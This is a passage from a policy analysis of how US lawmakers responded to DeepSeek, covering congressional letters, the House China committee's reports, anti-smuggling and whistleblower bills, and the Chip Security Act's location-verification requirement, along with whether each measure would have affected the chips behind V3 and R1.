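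Their argument about Singapore was weaker. They noted that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarterly statement, and that most of "these shipments" went to users outside Singapore. But the 22% is based on billing addresses, and most of the goods probably never entered the country. Requiring licences for buyers based in Singapore could still expose a front company there, but customs inspections would miss most of the trade.

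Moolenaar went further the next day. In his statement in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), he called for the government to use its powers over foreign information technology to block DeepSeek's operations in the United States altogether. Krishnamoorthi's statement stayed closer to the letter and focused on Americans' data and the need to protect the country's lead in AI.

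### Warren and Hawley's "export control failure"

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, addressed their letter of 3 February to Lutnick himself. They quoted his promise at the hearing to be "very strong" and asked him to act on it immediately if the Senate confirmed him. The copy from the Senate Banking Committee has four main requests:

- Strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule and resist Nvidia and other companies that wanted Trump to weaken or withdraw it.
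- Restrict the H20 and equivalent chips.
- Issue know-your-customer rules, which would oblige chip companies to find out who is really behind an order. The senators had in mind front companies for firms already on the blacklist, such as Huawei and the supercomputer maker Sugon.
- Put the Chinese memory maker CXMT on the Entity List and apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to it. That rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

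They also asked Lutnick to say by 18 February whether he would review how DeepSeek had obtained its chips, and whether he would add Nettrix, which they called an alias of Sugon, and the remaining factories of the chipmaker SMIC to the Entity List. They also wanted to know by then whether he would protect BIS from industry influence, for example by hiring senior staff who had never worked for the industry or its lobbyists.

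Warren and Hawley wrote that one conclusion was "beyond dispute: DeepSeek is an export control failure." They complained that the rules were badly written and corrected too late, which let Chinese companies stock up on H800s. They also complained that smugglers broke the rules by moving restricted chips such as the H100 through Singapore and other countries. If DeepSeek bought its H800s before October 2023, as Nvidia maintains, only the first complaint applies to V3 and R1. In that case, the senators' statement that DeepSeek "should not have been able to acquire" its chips is a criticism of the law as it stood in 2023, rather than a claim that anyone broke it.

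They cited a Bloomberg report from four days earlier, that US officials were investigating purchases through Singapore, as evidence that DeepSeek might also have had H100s. That investigation justified asking questions, but it did not support a conclusion "beyond dispute".

The senators made a more careful claim further on: with prompt and properly enforced controls, DeepSeek "would likely not have been able to train R1 as effectively". A rough calculation supports the caution of that wording. Suppose that BIS had barred the H800 from the start, leaving DeepSeek with the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer reportedly bought in 2021. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If DeepSeek had achieved a third of that on each chip, about the share it achieved on the H800, the whole stock would have performed about 10¹⁸ operations a second. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴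 operations:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 104 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days

In practice the run would have taken longer. The A100 cannot do the fast 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for V3, its links and memory might have slowed the work, and High-Flyer needed some of the chips for other purposes. At a third of the assumed efficiency, the run would have taken nearly four months, which is slow but not impossible. An earlier ban on the H800 would have left DeepSeek with less computing power for experiments and probably delayed V3. It is not clear that a ban would have prevented the model, because DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, already had a large stock of chips from before any controls existed.

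Several of Warren and Hawley's demands had little to do with DeepSeek, which gave them an occasion to press a case they could have made in December. Their complaints about CXMT, SMIC and Sugon concern China's ability to make its own chips and its military's access to computers. The footnoted sources on chip smuggling date from 2023 and 2024.

### The bills

Hawley had introduced a much more drastic measure five days before he signed the letter. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 January, would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it, starting 180 days after enactment. The Commerce Secretary would have 90 days to write the regulations, and deliberate violators would face the same criminal penalties as people who break export controls. The bill would also bar American companies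 from doing joint AI research with Chinese companies and from investing in Chinese AI. The senator's office presented it as a response to DeepSeek in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, which called DeepSeek "data-harvesting" and blamed it for the fall in technology shares.

The bill's definitions are extremely broad. "Technology" includes processors, memory, hard drives and cloud services made to run AI. "Artificial intelligence" includes any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover much ordinary software. The import ban covers intellectual property developed in China, so an American researcher who knowingly downloaded R1 could apparently commit a crime. The export ban would have stopped sales of the H20 without further action, making one of the requests in Hawley's letter unnecessary. Gupta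 and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, called the bill sweeping and warned that it might damage the American technical lead it was meant to protect. The bill has attracted little support in the Senate, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2025) lists no action after its referral to committee.

The other early bill was narrower and bipartisan. In February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It would ban the company's app from federal phones and computers, as Congress had done with TikTok in 2022. The bill aimed to protect government data and did not address chip exports.

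### Had the controls failed, or had they never been tried?

Others drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek and doubted that chip controls could work at all. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings published on the day of the hearing, argued that the controls might even be accelerating China's progress. It said Chinese engineers were learning to do more with limited computing power, while overly broad rules cost American companies sales abroad. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi acknowledged this view but rejected it, citing Lizzi Lee's article in The Wire China, "DeepSeek and the Strategic Limits of U.S. Sanctions", as an example.

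Nvidia, defending its own sales, said in January that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". The statement let opponents of the controls argue that China had caught up without breaking any rules, and let supporters argue that the rules had allowed too much.

The argument about efficiency is partly true. DeepSeek wrote software to cope with the H800's slowed links as a direct response to the controls. But V3's largest saving came from its mixture-of-experts design, which would have been just as attractive on unrestricted chips, since companies with plenty of H100s also want to train models cheaply.

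Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi answered the sceptics by citing DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had described the US "embargo on high-end chips" as a major obstacle. The translated interview they cited appeared in November 2024, a month before V3, so Liang was not excusing a disappointing model or commenting on the later debate. His remark is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted better chips and had trouble getting them. It doesn't refute the claim about efficiency, since a shortage can hold a company back and also lead it to use chips more efficiently.

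Dario Amodei made a fuller defence the same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. He denied that V3 was a break with the past. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 appeared roughly a year after the American models he compared it with, and he judged that matching it would take about half the computing power those models needed. Together, these two factors would make V3 about an eighth as expensive to train. He said that Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million to $40 million, V3's $5.6 million was between a fifth and a seventh as much, so V3 was no cheaper than the trend would suggest.

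This depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei called a guess. In a 2020 paper, his team estimated the gain from better algorithms alone at 1.68 times a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost a little under a third as much, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020, and the older figure left out improvements in hardware. SemiAnalysis also cited estimates of a fourfold annual fall, so his number is reasonable. But the conclusion that V3 was ordinary is less certain than he makes it sound in the essay.

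Cheaper training does not make companies buy fewer chips, he wrote, because they spend the savings on better models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most probably in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Smugglers might hide $1 billion in chips, he argued, but hiding $10 billion or $100 billion would be far harder. Controls could therefore fail to stop V3 and still stop China from building the AI he expected. American companies, which had more chips, would also soon be able to use any efficient methods DeepSeek found.

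Amodei also saw signs in DeepSeek's reported stock of chips that the controls were working. Without effective controls, he argued, the company would probably have bought only H100s. Instead it had a mixture, including H800s bought before they were banned and H20s made to comply with the rules. This is a fair inference about the quality of the chips, although it relies on the SemiAnalysis estimate of what DeepSeek owned. The mixture is weaker evidence that the controls made DeepSeek's models worse.

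The two defences of the controls are hard to reconcile. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi cited Liang's complaint as evidence that the embargo hurt DeepSeek. Amodei held that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than its American rivals, so its success was no surprise. They can both be right if the company had enough chips for V3 but too few for its next plans. In that case, though, V3 and R1 provide little evidence about how well strict controls work, because DeepSeek built them largely with chips bought before the controls were strict. This also seriously weakens the sceptics' argument that DeepSeek's success shows the controls are futile.

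Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the controls were for. Warren and Hawley thought the controls had failed if any Chinese model rivalled the leading American ones. Amodei thought they were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. BIS had set no threshold for success, either in number of chips or in model performance, so the same facts could count as failure to the two senators and progress to Amodei. All three still wanted to ban the H20.

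### What the demands would have changed

In the best-supported account of V3 and R1, DeepSeek trained both on H800s bought lawfully in 2023. The table shows how each measure demanded would have affected that supply if the measure had been in force from the start of that year.

| Demand | Who made it | Effect on the chips that trained V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster updates to the controls | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi; Warren and Hawley | Large: could have kept the H800 out of China |
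| A ban on all AI technology exports to China | Hawley's bill | Large: would have covered the H800 |
| Limits on the H20 | Both letters; Amodei | None, but would affect how DeepSeek runs its models |
| Strict licensing for Singapore and similar countries | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | None, since China could buy H800s directly |
| Know-your-customer rules | Warren and Hawley | None, since DeepSeek was not a forbidden customer |
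| A stronger AI Diffusion Rule | Warren and Hawley | Little or none: aimed mainly at other countries and cloud services |
| Entity List additions for CXMT, Nettrix and SMIC factories | Warren and Hawley | None: aimed at other Chinese companies |
| Limits on government use of Chinese AI | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi; Gottheimer and LaHood | None: aimed at data security |

The measures against smuggling could still have been sensible, because DeepSeek may have had H100s and other Chinese buyers certainly had ways to get restricted chips. But members of Congress were using the success of two models to argue for remedies that mostly would not have affected either model. The H20 limits make the most sense as a lesson from the H800. Nvidia had again designed a chip to fit just within the rules, and BIS could act before Chinese companies built up another stock.

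Neither letter asked for chip-level verification. Amodei's essay did not mention it, and nobody raised it in Lutnick's exchanges about DeepSeek with the five Republicans. The idea was easy to find. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri had recommended location verification only seven weeks before, and Warren and Hawley cited an earlier report on chip smuggling that Fist had co-written. The two senators instead chose know-your-customer rules to address the diversion they described. A location check would not have helped with the H800s, which were in China because US rules had let Nvidia sell them there.

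## The House China committee's report on DeepSeek, April 2025

On 16 April 2025, eleven weeks after Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to the National Security Advisor, the House China committee published an investigative report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee can investigate and recommend but cannot send bills to the House floor, so its influence depends on persuading other members. *DeepSeek Unmasked* offered little evidence about DeepSeek's own chips. It called for a requirement that exported chips include a way to verify their location, which neither letter of early 2025 had requested.

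### What the committee knew about the chips

The committee worded its main finding cautiously, writing that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted" from sale to China. It took the number from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips and 10,000 A100s, and reported it as "at least 60,000".

The word "currently" matters because the restrictions had changed over time. Every type of chip in the estimate was restricted on the day of publication, since the Commerce Department had extended the licence requirement to the H20 that same week. But only the H100s, a sixth of the total, were restricted when DeepSeek and High-Flyer are thought to have acquired them.

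The committee gathered new evidence on other subjects, including Chinese corporate records and a written statement from OpenAI. On the chips, its footnotes cite only SemiAnalysis, press articles, the 2022 export rule and Nvidia's financial filings. The committee used those filings to make its own chart, which shows that in January 2022 China accounted for 25% of Nvidia's sales and Singapore for less than 5%. After the controls began, Singapore's share overtook China's. The committee wrote that this "raises questions" about whether Chinese customers were diverting chips sold through Singapore.

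The chart has the same weakness as the 22% figure in the January letter: it shows where customers were billed, not where the chips were shipped. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) had noted ten weeks earlier that, according to Nvidia, most of the goods billed to Singapore went elsewhere. The committee acknowledged the difference between billing and shipping locations but treated it as suspicious. Even without smuggling, China's share would have fallen, because the controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China while sales elsewhere grew.

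The committee went further than its source when it wrote that Singapore had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek". The charge was fraud, and the headline of the Reuters article cited in the footnote attributes even the link to Nvidia chips to the media. Five days later, the error had spread to *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, which described the three as arrested for violating US export controls.

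The report contained little new on chips, but its other findings help explain why it carried weight. The committee said DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to the state-owned China Mobile, though it conceded that the extent was unconfirmed. It also said that DeepSeek censored answers and had very probably copied American models by distillation. OpenAI, a competitor, had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. Members of Congress with no interest in chip thresholds could object to any of this, and the committee's senior Republican and senior Democrat had both put their names to the report.

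### How "reportedly" disappeared

The press release issued the same day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), made much stronger claims. Under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement", it stated that developing DeepSeek had "reportedly" taken more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, and that the company might have evaded the controls to get them. In the report, 60,000 is an estimate of the chips DeepSeek could use for any purpose, and the company trained V3 on 2,048.

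Under another heading, "Corporate Complicity", the report charges that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, ordered a modified chip to exploit loopholes after the restrictions of October 2023, although it dates that order to 2022. It also describes such products as the most advanced chips "permissible" under the controls, which criticizes the rules as much as Nvidia.

The committee's Democrats issued their own version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). They kept the chip claim but dropped the phrase "Corporate Complicity". They also wrote that DeepSeek was "likely" trained on material taken from US models, a claim the Republican release made without the word "likely".

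Later statements went further still. On 25 April the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), said that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek and that the company had acquired them "via shell companies and third-party vendors". The report contains no such finding. In July Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that the report had detailed how H20s "directly enabled" the development of R1. The committee had listed H20s among DeepSeek's probable chips but had not connected them with R1, which DeepSeek later said it trained on H800s. Looking back on its findings in April 2026, the committee said without qualification that it had shown Chinese models benefiting from "training on restricted Nvidia chips".

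The committee published nothing that year to justify the change for V3 and R1. The Nvidia records that Moolenaar quoted in January 2026 mention H800s. A member who read only the later documents could reasonably but wrongly have believed that Congress had traced R1 to smuggled chips.

### The enforcement proposals

The committee wanted the H20 controlled, which the Commerce Department had just done, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models. Its proposals for enforcing and administering the chip rules were these:

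- More money for BIS, whose budget had not kept up with its growing duties. The committee named no amount.
- Rewards and legal protection for people who report export violations.
- A possible duty on makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to track who ends up using their products and to file reports with BIS. The committee asked only that the government "consider" this.
- Closer scrutiny of exports to places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, with more prosecutions and agreements with foreign law enforcement.
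- Location verification for some exported chips.
- Controls on remote access to data centres that use American chips.
- Monitoring of the smuggling networks most important to China's AI progress, by the Commerce Department and others.
- A Senate-confirmed head for the Pentagon office that takes part in export decisions, to give security more weight against commerce.

The committee recommended requiring companies to install "on-chip location verification capabilities" before BIS could license them to send restricted chips to countries with a high risk of diversion to China. This is stricter than the CNAS proposal of December 2024, which only presumed denial for chips without the feature, leaving room for exceptions.

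The proposal is one sentence long, and the committee did not say how precise the check should be, who would run the servers or what BIS should do when a chip stopped responding. "On-chip" could mean new hardware or the firmware update that Brass and Aarne had in mind, and the two differ greatly in cost and delay. A condition on licences also would not apply to exports that need no licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, due to take effect the following month, would have brought far more countries under the licensing system. After the Trump administration rescinded the rule, the committee's condition would have applied to exports to far fewer countries.

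Few people seem to have noticed the location verification proposal. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's summary for clients, highlights BIS funding and whistleblower rewards but omits location verification, as do both press releases. The proposal also does not follow from the committee's findings. A location check would not have affected the H800s. It might have exposed some of the suspected H100s if smugglers had taken them to China and Nvidia had built the feature in time.

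### Paying people to report smuggling

Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) on 10 April, six days before the committee published its report. Like the committee's proposal for whistleblowers, the bill would protect them from retaliation and give them a share of the penalty. The committee did not mention the bill.

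The bill would work in the following way:

1. A person reports a violation through a secure BIS website, or anonymously, for instance through a lawyer. Foreigners qualify as well as Americans.
2. Within 60 days BIS decides whether the report is credible and, if it is, opens an investigation. It has a further 180 days to finish, unless the case is particularly complex.
3. If the information leads to a fine, BIS may pay the informant between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. A fine of $10 million would bring $1 million to $3 million.

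Under the bill, an employer who punished an informant could have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages. It bars awards to compliance staff and auditors who learned of a violation through their work, unless they first told the company and then waited 120 days.

Including foreigners matters because the people most likely to see smuggled chips are warehouse workers and data-centre technicians in Southeast Asia. The weakness is that BIS can pay informants only from fines it has collected, and a shell company in Malaysia may vanish before it pays anything. An informant therefore has much more to gain by exposing an American supplier with assets than by exposing the smuggler.

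Neither the bill's findings nor the announcement by Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025), mentions DeepSeek. The announcement instead cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of over $100 million. The sponsors may still have had DeepSeek in mind.

Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House in November 2025. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, the bill's cosponsors include Gottheimer and LaHood, who had earlier proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, with Moolenaar's public support. The Senate passed its own version on 20 May, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. Senator Mike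 Rounds's office described the vote as unanimous. Kean also offered the text as an amendment to the House's defence bill.

### The request for Nvidia's records

On the day of the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia and gave it until 30 April to reply. They asked for its communications with DeepSeek and any contracts with Chinese entities under US restrictions. They also asked about customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and about who was really using the chips, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal (2025). They singled out Malaysia and Singapore.

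Sales records of this kind would have been better evidence than anything in the report. The threshold was low enough to catch an order like the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case that Fist and his co-authors described, but a careful smuggler could have stayed below it by splitting the order among five or six front companies.

Nvidia responded publicly the same day. Newsio's *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter’* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, has the fullest account. The company said that it followed the government's directions, that the industry exported to "well-known companies worldwide", and that if the government felt otherwise, "it would instruct us". It also said that its Singapore revenue reflected billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that the goods went to "other locations, including the United States and Taiwan, not to China".

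This answers the committee's chart fairly well but doesn't address diversion, which happens after the first delivery. Nvidia can know that it sent a server to Taiwan, where manufacturers assemble many AI systems, without knowing where the finished machine is a year later. Nvidia eventually gave the committee records, but those Moolenaar quoted in January 2026 concern its technical help to DeepSeek and its plans to distribute DeepSeek's models. He reported nothing from the records about customers in Singapore or Malaysia.

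### The second report, April 2026

Exactly a year after *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the committee published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a broader study of how China obtains chipmaking equipment, chips and AI models. This time it could cite American prosecutions. In one, a defendant pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which warehouse workers relabelled the chips with an invented brand name. In another, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates over the diversion of $2.5 billion in servers. Most of the cases were still allegations, and the committee did not name DeepSeek as the buyer in any of them. It had tied the Singapore arrests to DeepSeek in 2025, but its new account of them does not mention the company.

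Its remedies had changed as well:

| Subject | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-level verification | Location verification as a condition of some export licences | Pass the Chip Security Act |
| Whistleblowers | Create a reward programme | No recommendation |
| Tracking of users | Consider making chipmakers report end users | Chief executives to certify high-risk licence applications personally |
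| Shell companies | No specific measure | Pass the STOP Shells Act, which extends controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted firms |
| Resources and penalties | More money for BIS; more prosecutions | Staff and resources for BIS and the Justice Department; higher civil and criminal penalties |
| Remote access | General controls on data centres and models | Licences for cloud access; pass the Remote Access Security Act |
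| Copying of US models | Security standards for AI developers | Treat it as industrial espionage; consider DeepSeek and two other companies for the Entity List |

In 2025 the committee mostly described what BIS should do, but in 2026 it mostly named bills for Congress to pass. It was probably still interested in the whistleblower recommendation despite leaving it out, since Moolenaar supported the bill six days later.

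The committee no longer insisted that verification rely on location alone. It endorsed the Chip Security Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary require "whatever technical measures can reliably detect unlawful diversion". The prosecutions were a stronger argument for such measures than DeepSeek had been. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive auditors. A dummy server can fool an inspector who counts boxes, but it can't answer a cryptographic challenge that requires the secret key of a chip that is in China.

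The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act three weeks before the China committee backed it (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The China committee's press release, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), lists four other bills but not this one.

One of those four, the Remote Access Security Act, concerns remote use of chips, which a location check cannot detect. The committee cited reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia.

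## The Chip Security Act as introduced in May 2025

Three weeks after the House China committee proposed location verification, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill to require it. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced almost the same text in the House a week later, on 15 May.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate on 8 May. The official text of S. 1705, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), carries that date, as does the press release from Cotton's office, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), which says he introduced the bill "today". The Hill's *Cotton unveils legislation requiring location verification for advanced AI chip exports* says Cotton introduced it on a Friday, which was 9 May, and Mulligan also gives 9 May. The discrepancy is probably because Cotton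 wrote about the bill on X that day.

### What the bill would require

Section 4 of the bill sets out five duties for the Commerce Secretary:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, require every covered product to have a mechanism for location verification before anyone exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
2. Within the same 180 days, require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they get credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to.
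3. Within a year, study what further mechanisms would help and report to Congress.
4. Within two years of finishing the study, require any further mechanisms that the Secretary considers appropriate.
5. Within two years of the bill becoming law, and then annually for three years, review new mechanisms and recommend where export rules could become more flexible for chips that have them.

The bill defines its coverage by the classification numbers on BIS's list of controlled goods. It covers chips under 3A090, which BIS created for advanced computing chips in October 2022, and computers under the matching number, 4A090. It also covers 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which are for goods that BIS controls for other reasons but that also meet the limits for AI chips. These classes depend largely on performance, so they include some graphics cards for video games, as noted in the headline of OODA Loop's *U.S.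 inks bill to force geo-tracking tech*. Coverage depends on a chip's class, not on whether it needs a licence, so the bill probably does not cover the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall below the limits.

The requirement would apply to exports to every country, including close allies. The bill is therefore much broader than the proposals from CNAS and the House China committee, which tied the feature to licences for certain countries. Under the bill, a chip would need the feature even if the exporter needed no licence, which mattered more after the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

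The bill leaves most of the practical questions to the Secretary. It defines a chip security mechanism as almost any software, firmware or hardware feature, or any physical security measure. It does not specify how accurately or how often a chip must verify its location, who would run the servers, or what should happen if a chip stops responding. CSIS suggested export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and software authentication as possible mechanisms, but the original text mentions none of them.

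The bill's main guidance is that the first checks must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. This wording favours a firmware update for existing designs over new hardware, but a reluctant Secretary could also satisfy it with a very crude check. Cotton's office said the longer timetable for further mechanisms allowed for the years it takes to develop a generation of chips.

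Six months is a short time to settle questions Brass and Aarne had left open a year earlier. Supporters could point out that much of the technology already existed. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), two sources with direct knowledge said that Google already tracked the AI chips in its data centres. But Google runs those data centres itself and has no reason to deceive its own system, whereas a regulator would be checking chips in buildings run by others, some of whom might be smugglers.

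The reporting duty depends on what an exporter happens to learn. The bill does not require a company to look for missing chips, and if BIS or a contractor ran the checks, the company might not see the results. The duty also applies only to recipients of "a license or other authorization", so it may not cover sales that need neither.

Three further powers are optional. The Secretary "may" verify the location and ownership of exported chips, keep a record of their locations and users, and require licence holders to supply the information for it. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-led the House bill, said in a talk on 31 May that the legislation included a mandate for manufacturers and distributors to maintain a database of where all their chips were (Foster 2025, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*). The text contains no such mandate. The bill also provides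 no money for BIS and sets no penalties of its own.

The Senate and House versions of the *Chip Security Act* differ in one respect. Cotton's Senate bill would have the Commerce Secretary carry out the study and the annual reviews with the Secretary of Defense, who has no role in the House bill.

### Where the bill came from

Foster is a physicist who designed chips during his scientific career. On 5 May 2025, three days before Cotton's bill, Reuters reported Foster's earliest known public proposal to track exported chips. He had evidently been working on it for some time, because he told Reuters he had received "enough input" to begin detailed discussions with chip companies. Cotton's bill is the earliest known sign of his interest in chip tracking. Neither man is known to have proposed it before DeepSeek released R1, although either could have worked on the idea privately.

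Reuters described the same design as the 2024 think-tank papers. The article quoted one of their authors, Tim Fist, who was by then at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank.

How Foster's plan became Cotton's bill is less clear. Moolenaar told Reuters that his committee strongly supported location tracking and that he planned to meet members of both chambers that week to discuss legislation. Huizenga was the lead sponsor of the House bill and Foster was second, a point on which Reuters corrected its story *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Republicans controlled the House, so a Republican lead gave the bill a better chance.

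Foster's original plan would have not only tracked chips but also stopped them from starting up without a valid licence. In his talk, he said the owner would renew the licence about every six months, and the chip would check it against an internal clock each time it started. The introduced bill reduced this to one item in the study, "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips.

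If the Secretary found such a lock appropriate, the bill would oblige the Secretary to require it without another vote in Congress, so Foster was only partly right to call this "a study but not a mandate". The study must also cover protection against tampering and "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing.

Foster and Cotton supported the bill for different reasons, and Foster told his audience that they agreed on "approximately nothing" else. Foster wanted the six or eight countries that control the supply of advanced chips to issue operating licences together, and he hoped that negotiating the conditions would make international AI safety conferences "mean something". He called this his "endgame". Cotton presented location verification as a way to sell more American chips abroad safely.

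### The sponsors and DeepSeek

The official record of the House *Chip Security Act* lists eight original sponsors, four from each party. Four of them had already acted on DeepSeek:

- Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had written the January letter to the National Security Advisor and released the House China committee's report. They had also joined the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) as original cosponsors.
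- Gottheimer and LaHood had introduced that device ban. They had also urged state governors to adopt bans of their own, according to Darin LaHood's office's *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*. LaHood sat on the House China committee as well.

The other four were Huizenga, Foster, Rick Crawford and Ted Lieu. Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, chaired the House Intelligence Committee, and Lieu was a California Democrat. None of them had signed the January letter or originally sponsored the device ban.

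A lawmaker's earlier record on DeepSeek does not show that the company led them to support chip tracking. Gottheimer and LaHood had argued for the device ban because of concerns about surveillance and misinformation, according to PBS's *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were working on export controls before most of Washington had heard of DeepSeek. In May 2024 they helped introduce the ENFORCE Act, which would give BIS authority to control exports of AI systems, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Bill to Stop Adversaries from Gaining Access* (2024).

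In May 2025, the bill's sponsors cited smuggling in general much more than DeepSeek. Cotton's release does not mention the company. The joint House announcement, *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), presents the bill as a response to "ongoing reports of AI chips being smuggled into China". Moolenaar spoke of shell companies, the Chinese military and surveillance. The announcement mentions DeepSeek only in its closing lines, which note that the committee's recent report "highlighted" the issue. The release from Bill Huizenga's office, *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, follows the same pattern.

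LaHood was the exception, saying in *LaHood, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that American technology must not "power CCP propaganda machines, like DeepSeek". His office added that the bill responded to evidence that chips were "potentially funneled into China through shell companies" to support software such as DeepSeek's. The word "potentially" makes this claim more careful than the committee's newsletter of three weeks earlier.

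Journalists made the connection to DeepSeek more readily than most of the bill's sponsors did. Reuters wrote on 5 May that smuggling had "taken on new urgency" after DeepSeek, and cited SemiAnalysis for the claim that DeepSeek had built its systems with chips "prohibited for sale to China". Reuters left out SemiAnalysis's account of H800s and H20s that China could lawfully buy at the time. The summary of an S&P Global podcast with Foster, *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (Reynolds, 2025), says reports of smuggling emerged after the news about DeepSeek, although the press had covered smuggling in 2023 and 2024.

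The House China committee later gave DeepSeek a larger role in the bill's origins. It said, in an account carried by ThePrint's *US lawmakers push for Chip Security Act*, that the sponsors had acted "in direct response to mounting evidence", including the DeepSeek report. By 2026 the committee was describing the bill as a response to concerns it had raised in that report, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House Panel Passes Chip Security Act to Curb Semiconductor Smuggling*.

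### Would the bill have stopped DeepSeek?

The bill would require location verification only when someone exports a chip or later transfers it to another country or user. Chips already in Chinese data centres, including those used for V3 and R1, would not need it, and Nvidia would not have to update older chips.

A fairer test is to assume that the same rules and a working check were in place when DeepSeek acquired each kind of computing power.

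| Known or alleged source of computing power | Likely effect of location verification |
|---|---|
| H800s bought lawfully in 2023 | None |
| H20s bought lawfully | None |
| Smuggled H100s | Could have detected the move to China, but would not have blocked the chips |
| Smuggled Blackwells | Could have detected the move to China, but would not have blocked the chips |
| Chips rented in foreign data centres | None |

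The bill would not have covered the H800 while Nvidia was free to sell it to China. Even if the chips had included location verification, it would have shown them in a country where Nvidia could legally sell them.

The H20s raise the same problem. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had "thousands" more on order. Only a direct limit on the chip could have stopped those sales.

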